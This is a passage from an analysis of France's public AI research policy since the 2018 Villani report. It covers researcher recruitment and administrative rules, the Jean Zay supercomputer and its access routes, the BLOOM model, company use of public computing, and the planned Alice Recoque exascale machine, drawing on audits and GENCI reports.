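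It is also unclear how many of these people public research will be able to employ. In 2023 the auditors recommended forecasting how many teachers, lecturers and researchers with AI training France would need. Two years later, this was the only one of their seven recommendations on which they found no progress.

### Purchasing cards and school places

Villani treated paperwork as a recruitment problem. A foreign researcher who gives up on a French post because of the forms and delays will tell colleagues. French researchers abroad don't need to apply to learn about the paperwork, because friends at home have already told them.

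Villani wanted the institutes to hire and buy under rules like those for foundations or non-profit associations, which can decide faster than public bodies. Researchers would pay for equipment with purchasing cards, and managers would check spending on work assignments afterwards instead of approving it in advance. One national office would handle contracts and legal questions for the whole network, while each institute kept control of its budget. Foreign recruits and students would get help with residence permits, housing, school places and jobs for their spouses.

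Checking spending afterwards is sensible for small sums. Prior approval delays every purchase to stop the few improper ones, whereas a later check takes up time only for the purchases an auditor picks. Later checks will let some misuse through, which is probably acceptable for a €2,000 computer. For a large machine or a permanent appointment, however, the delay does little harm compared with a mistake.

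Villani did not say who should run the national office. He described a research institute whose mission was to make scientific excellence serve technology transfer and society, which sounds very much like Inria, the employer of the only researcher on his team. But in 2018 the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research gave Inria, as the network's coordinator, responsibility for scientific leadership, expert advice, international cooperation and support for start-ups, but not for the institutes' hiring and purchasing.

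The ministry's measures for attracting talent did not include purchasing cards or foundation-style hiring either. The state did take up some of the smaller ideas. It required model contracts and was revising the French Tech Visa to make it easier for foreign researchers and entrepreneurs to come.

Candidates for university posts normally need a national body to declare them qualified before they can apply. The 2020 law let universities ask, until September 2024, to skip this step for particular posts in most subjects. The university's own selection committee then judged the candidate with advice from two specialists. This would help someone with a foreign career who didn't know the French procedure, but it made paperwork for the university, which needed its board's approval and then a government decree.

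The law also addressed Villani's complaint that too few grant proposals succeeded. It gave the ANR €403 million more for research projects in 2021 than in 2020, with the increase due to reach €1 billion a year by 2027. The extra money should mean fewer rejected proposals, as long as researchers don't respond by submitting more.

Much of the AI strategy's second phase came under France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan. Any decision above €15 million under the plan needs approval from an executive committee and then from the Prime Minister, which takes several months. The Cour des comptes wants the state to stop relying on calls for projects to run its AI research policy and to give universities funding they can plan around for several years, much as Villani had asked in 2018.

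### Recruiting from abroad

The Cour des comptes concluded that France had attracted fewer AI researchers from abroad than it had aimed for, including through the Choose France scheme. People in the field told the auditors this was because salaries were unattractive and newcomers got no help settling in.

Villani's report had identified both problems seven years earlier. The auditors do not measure how much each one matters, and people who work in public research have an interest in blaming low pay. The second complaint is still significant because it would have been much cheaper to fix. An office that finds flats and school places costs little compared with a general pay rise, and it can help a foreign historian as easily as a foreign AI researcher, which avoids arguments about special treatment for AI.

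The government announced its next attempt, Choose France for Science, in April 2025. The plan's AI component includes the postponed €40 million for chairs in universities that create permanent posts. These chairs are closer to what Villani wanted than the earlier ones, since a researcher moving to France could expect a job there after the grant ended. But at the time of the 2025 audit, the state had not yet chosen an agency to run the programme.

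## Providing computing power for public research

Little more than a year after Villani's report, France had a new research supercomputer with more than a thousand processors suited to AI. It is now about eight times as powerful as it was then. The state never set up the cloud package that Villani proposed alongside the supercomputer.

### A supercomputer for some, a cloud for the rest

Researchers train neural networks mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. With more GPUs, they can finish experiments sooner. Villani thought the big technology companies had an almost unlimited supply of GPUs, and he wanted the 3IA institutes to have something comparable.

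Villani expected only a few projects to need thousands of GPUs at once, and he proposed a supercomputer designed entirely for AI to serve them. Most projects would need a few dozen GPUs, but quickly, and often with an unusual mix of hardware or software. For these, he proposed a package of computing time and storage on a commercial cloud, where a company rents out its computers over the internet. The supplier would be European, because he hoped the deal would also help a European cloud industry grow.

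The supercomputer would be free and reserved for French research, starting with the 3IA institutes and the companies working with them on joint projects. Villani ruled out paying users because he thought charging some people would lead to conditions on everyone's use. He does not explain how, but the worry is reasonable, since an operator with paying customers has to measure and bill their use and guarantee service. He borrowed his access rules from Allistene, an alliance of French research bodies in computing. Researchers could use one part of the machine freely, with checks afterwards, and another part would be reserved.

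### Was Jean Zay already on order?

The job of providing this computing power went to GENCI, the public company that buys supercomputers for French research. Its machine, Jean Zay, began operating in 2019 at IDRIS, the CNRS computing centre in Orsay, south of Paris.

GENCI's review of the year, *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*, traces Jean Zay to the Villani report. But it also says that IDRIS was already renewing its equipment in 2018, and that GENCI added the AI researchers' needs to a tender it was running for the centre. The machines at IDRIS dated from 2013, according to a presentation by Proux (2018) of GENCI. *Au service de la recherche scientifique, l'innovation, et la compétitivité des entreprises* (Lavocat, Quentel and Proux, 2019) lists their replacement as one step in a ten-year investment plan for all three national computing centres.

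GENCI does not say whether the tender had opened by March 2018, when Villani published his report. IDRIS would very probably have received a new supercomputer at about that time even without the report, which more likely influenced how many GPUs the machine contained and who could use them.

GENCI also rejected part of his design. Villani had insisted that an AI machine differs greatly from the conventional supercomputers used to simulate climates or molecules. After talking to AI researchers, GENCI concluded that one machine could serve both groups, which saved money and energy. So Proux, Théodorou and Voury (2020) describe Jean Zay in *GENCI* as only partly dedicated to AI.

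GENCI argues that this choice proved right in 2025, when for the first time it gave more computing hours to AI used in other sciences than to research on AI itself. Its own figures make that hard to believe, since the committee for AI research awarded 74 million of the nearly 100 million GPU-hours (one GPU working for an hour) that went to AI projects. A weaker version of the argument holds up, because 495 of the year's 1,693 AI projects came through the committees for other sciences, and a shared machine suits those users well.

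### Where the €170 million was going

In November 2018 the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research announced that France and the European Commission would invest more than €170 million in computing for AI by 2022. The new machine would have more than 1,000 GPUs, and Facebook would give $3 million.

Most of this budget was for a future "exascale" machine, one that can do a billion billion operations a second. France and the Commission were each to put €80 million towards the AI share of that machine, which left little more than €10 million for the AI part of Jean Zay. Compared with that sum, Facebook's gift was a real help, and it came from one of the companies whose recruiting had worried Villani.

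### Easier access, but no cloud

GENCI did simplify access, on Allistene's advice. Since 2019 AI researchers have been able to use a procedure called dynamic access, which involves no selection committee. GENCI's *Rapport d'activités* for 2025 describes it alongside two more demanding routes:

| Route | Size of allocation | Applications | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over a year | All year, answer within days | No committee |
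| Regular | Above that, up to several million hours over a year | Twice a year | Scientific and technical experts |
| Strategic (new in 2025) | Several hundred thousand GPU-hours over two or three months | Trial with six projects | Chosen from the regular projects |

Fifty thousand GPU-hours can run 32 GPUs for about two months, so dynamic access covers much of the ordinary demand Villani had in mind. Doctoral students can apply for it in their own name, which the regular route does not allow. All these routes are free, but users must publish their results.

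Even the largest allocations, the strategic ones, fall short of the thousands of GPUs Villani wrote of. Half a million GPU hours over ten weeks is enough to run about 300 GPUs continuously.

The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research left the cloud package out of the computing section of its 2018 plan, and the Cour des comptes lists nothing like it in the strategy's computing budget for 2023 to 2025. Dynamic access meets part of the same need, but a researcher who wants to try a different kind of chip the same day still has to rent one.

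The project closest to a successor is CLUSSTER, which aims to combine public and private cloud services for AI. The computer maker Eviden leads it with state funding. Proux (2024) said it would give users a continuous range of public and private machines for open research, confidential research and commercial work. In its review of 2025, GENCI still described this as a future service.

### Eight times the power and still too small

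Jean Zay opened with a capacity of 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion operations a second. At the time, the American supercomputer Summit had 200 petaflop/s and Switzerland's Piz Daint had 25. Extensions in 2020 and 2022 raised Jean Zay's capacity to 37 petaflop/s.

The largest extension came after President Macron announced new money for computing in June 2023. The state paid €40 million and GENCI €5 million for 1,456 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which raised the total to 126 petaflop/s. The CNRS had expected the new section to be fully open by early summer 2024, but the official inauguration took place in May 2025, and IDRIS opened the section to all research communities after that.

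So Jean Zay still has a lower performance rating than Summit had in 2019. The comparison is a little unfair, because these ratings are for high-precision arithmetic. Much AI training uses lower precision, at which recent GPUs are far faster than Summit's.

The Cour des comptes puts demand for the extended machine at more than five times the supply. Pierre-François Lavallée, who runs IDRIS, says in GENCI's annual report that requests for the new section are only two to three times what is available. Requests may also overstate need, since people who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more. In 2025 the AI committee's projects used only about half of their awarded hours, although some awards still had months to run. The shortage is real, as requests have exceeded capacity after every extension, but a machine five times the size might not fill up immediately.

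The Cour des comptes estimated that Jean Zay would use 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, at a cost of about €3.4 million, which the CNRS pays alone. Some of the machine's heat warms the equivalent of 1,500 homes nearby.

### The engineers who make it usable

Moving a model's training from one GPU to two hundred requires someone who can divide the model or the data among them, keep them all busy and restart the work when one fails. Few laboratories employ such a person.

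The strategy therefore paid for a network of engineers at Jean Zay and four regional centres, who help academic and company users. According to the Cour des comptes, combining a machine with a dedicated support team later helped inspire the European Commission's "AI Factories" programme.

Keeping the team together proved harder than buying the GPUs. The state announced in June 2023 that it would extend and strengthen the network, but did not commit any money until December 2024. By June 2025 it had paid out €39.6 million of the €40 million for the extension of Jean Zay, but only €1.3 million of the €10 million for the engineers. The auditors report that the delay made it difficult to manage these staff. Engineers with this experience can easily find work at a company, so eighteen months of uncertainty about their jobs created a serious risk that they would leave.

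### What happened to BLOOM

Jean Zay's best-known product is BLOOM, a language model that anyone can download. BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, trained it there in 2022. The training took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs and used about 1.1 million GPU-hours, more than twenty times the current limit for dynamic access. The newest section of Jean Zay would take about a month at full capacity to supply that many.

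The Cour des comptes calls the project a scientific success because BLOOM performed about as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. This is slightly generous, as GPT-3 had come out two years earlier. But a largely academic team had used a public machine to build an open model on the scale of a leading company's.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after BLOOM, but the French-trained model led to nothing comparable. The auditors blame the lack of a strong body to follow up on the project and bring together companies and enough money.

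That explanation is plausible, because more time on Jean Zay would not have closed the gap between BLOOM and ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained its model further to hold conversations and put it on a free public website. Someone would have had to do the same for BLOOM and then pay to run it. Villani expected running a trained model to take far less hardware than training it. This is true for one user but not for a hundred million, and a free research machine would not have served the general public. A French ChatGPT would have needed a commercial data centre and an owner willing to lose money on it for some time.

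### Companies on a research machine

According to GENCI, universities and research bodies had 88% of the AI projects on its machines in 2025 and 79% of the GPU-hours. Companies had the rest. Physics and the life sciences each accounted for about a fifth of the AI projects, and health for 16%.

GENCI gives a very different figure for Jean Zay's newest section, which has the H100s. It says that companies used 70% of the hours there, or around 630,000 a year. These numbers cannot describe the whole section, because they imply a total of 900,000 hours, while 1,456 GPUs running all year supply nearly 13 million. GENCI also reports that one company, LightOn, used 800,000 hours there in 2025, more than the figure it gives for all companies together. The 70% may cover only certain allocations or part of the year, but GENCI does not explain it. The 21% figure for all GPUs is safer to use.

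Companies have freer access to public computing power than Villani intended. He proposed admitting them as partners in joint projects with researchers. GENCI lets a company registered in France apply on its own if it publishes its results. Private bodies such as startups lead 9% of all applications, counting both AI and other fields. According to the Cour des comptes, use is free for open research, which makes up the great majority of cases, and available at reduced cost otherwise. A few users therefore seem to pay, which Villani had wanted to avoid.

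A company can publish its work and still sell it. LightOn built the model it trained on Jean Zay into its commercial platform, which staff of the Paris regional government now use to help summarise reports. Valeo, a car parts manufacturer, used the machine to train a driving system on YouTube videos.

There is a good case for giving small French companies access, since they cannot afford their own clusters and other researchers can build on what they publish. But when requests exceed supply several times over, giving LightOn an hour leaves less time for laboratories, which are less able to buy it elsewhere. Charging the larger companies would ease the problem, but it would introduce the billing and conditions that Villani wanted to avoid.

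### The exascale machine

The large machine in the 2018 budget is called Alice Recoque, after a French pioneer of AI. Eviden is building it for the CEA's computing centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Lavocat and colleagues had scheduled the exascale project for 2022–23. GENCI now expects installation to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and users to start at the end of 2027.

Alice Recoque will exceed one exaflop/s, about eight times the capacity of Jean Zay, and will cost €554 million including five years of operation. French AI researchers will get only part of its computing time, because it will also run conventional simulations, and the European Union, the Netherlands and Greece are helping to pay for it and will presumably want a share.

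Jean Zay will also need money. Half of its GPUs date from the machine's first years, and one of GENCI's shareholders warns in the annual report that the budget for replacing the oldest parts is very uncertain.

AI Factory France, which opened in late 2025, mainly offers services, giving researchers and companies a single entry point for computing time, training and expert help. GENCI coordinates it with Inria, on a budget of €30 million over three years. It also helped launch Dalia, a small machine at IDRIS with 72 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs.

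All of this is small compared with the computing power now used to train the largest models. According to the Cour des comptes, the European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each, almost seventy times as many as the newest section of Jean Zay. The auditors do not think the French state can pay for most of the infrastructure on that scale. They expect private companies to own much of it, with some public subsidy, and want the state to negotiate terms on which public researchers can use it. Villani's cloud package would have given researchers similar access to private machines, and the state would have had several years' experience of buying computing time.
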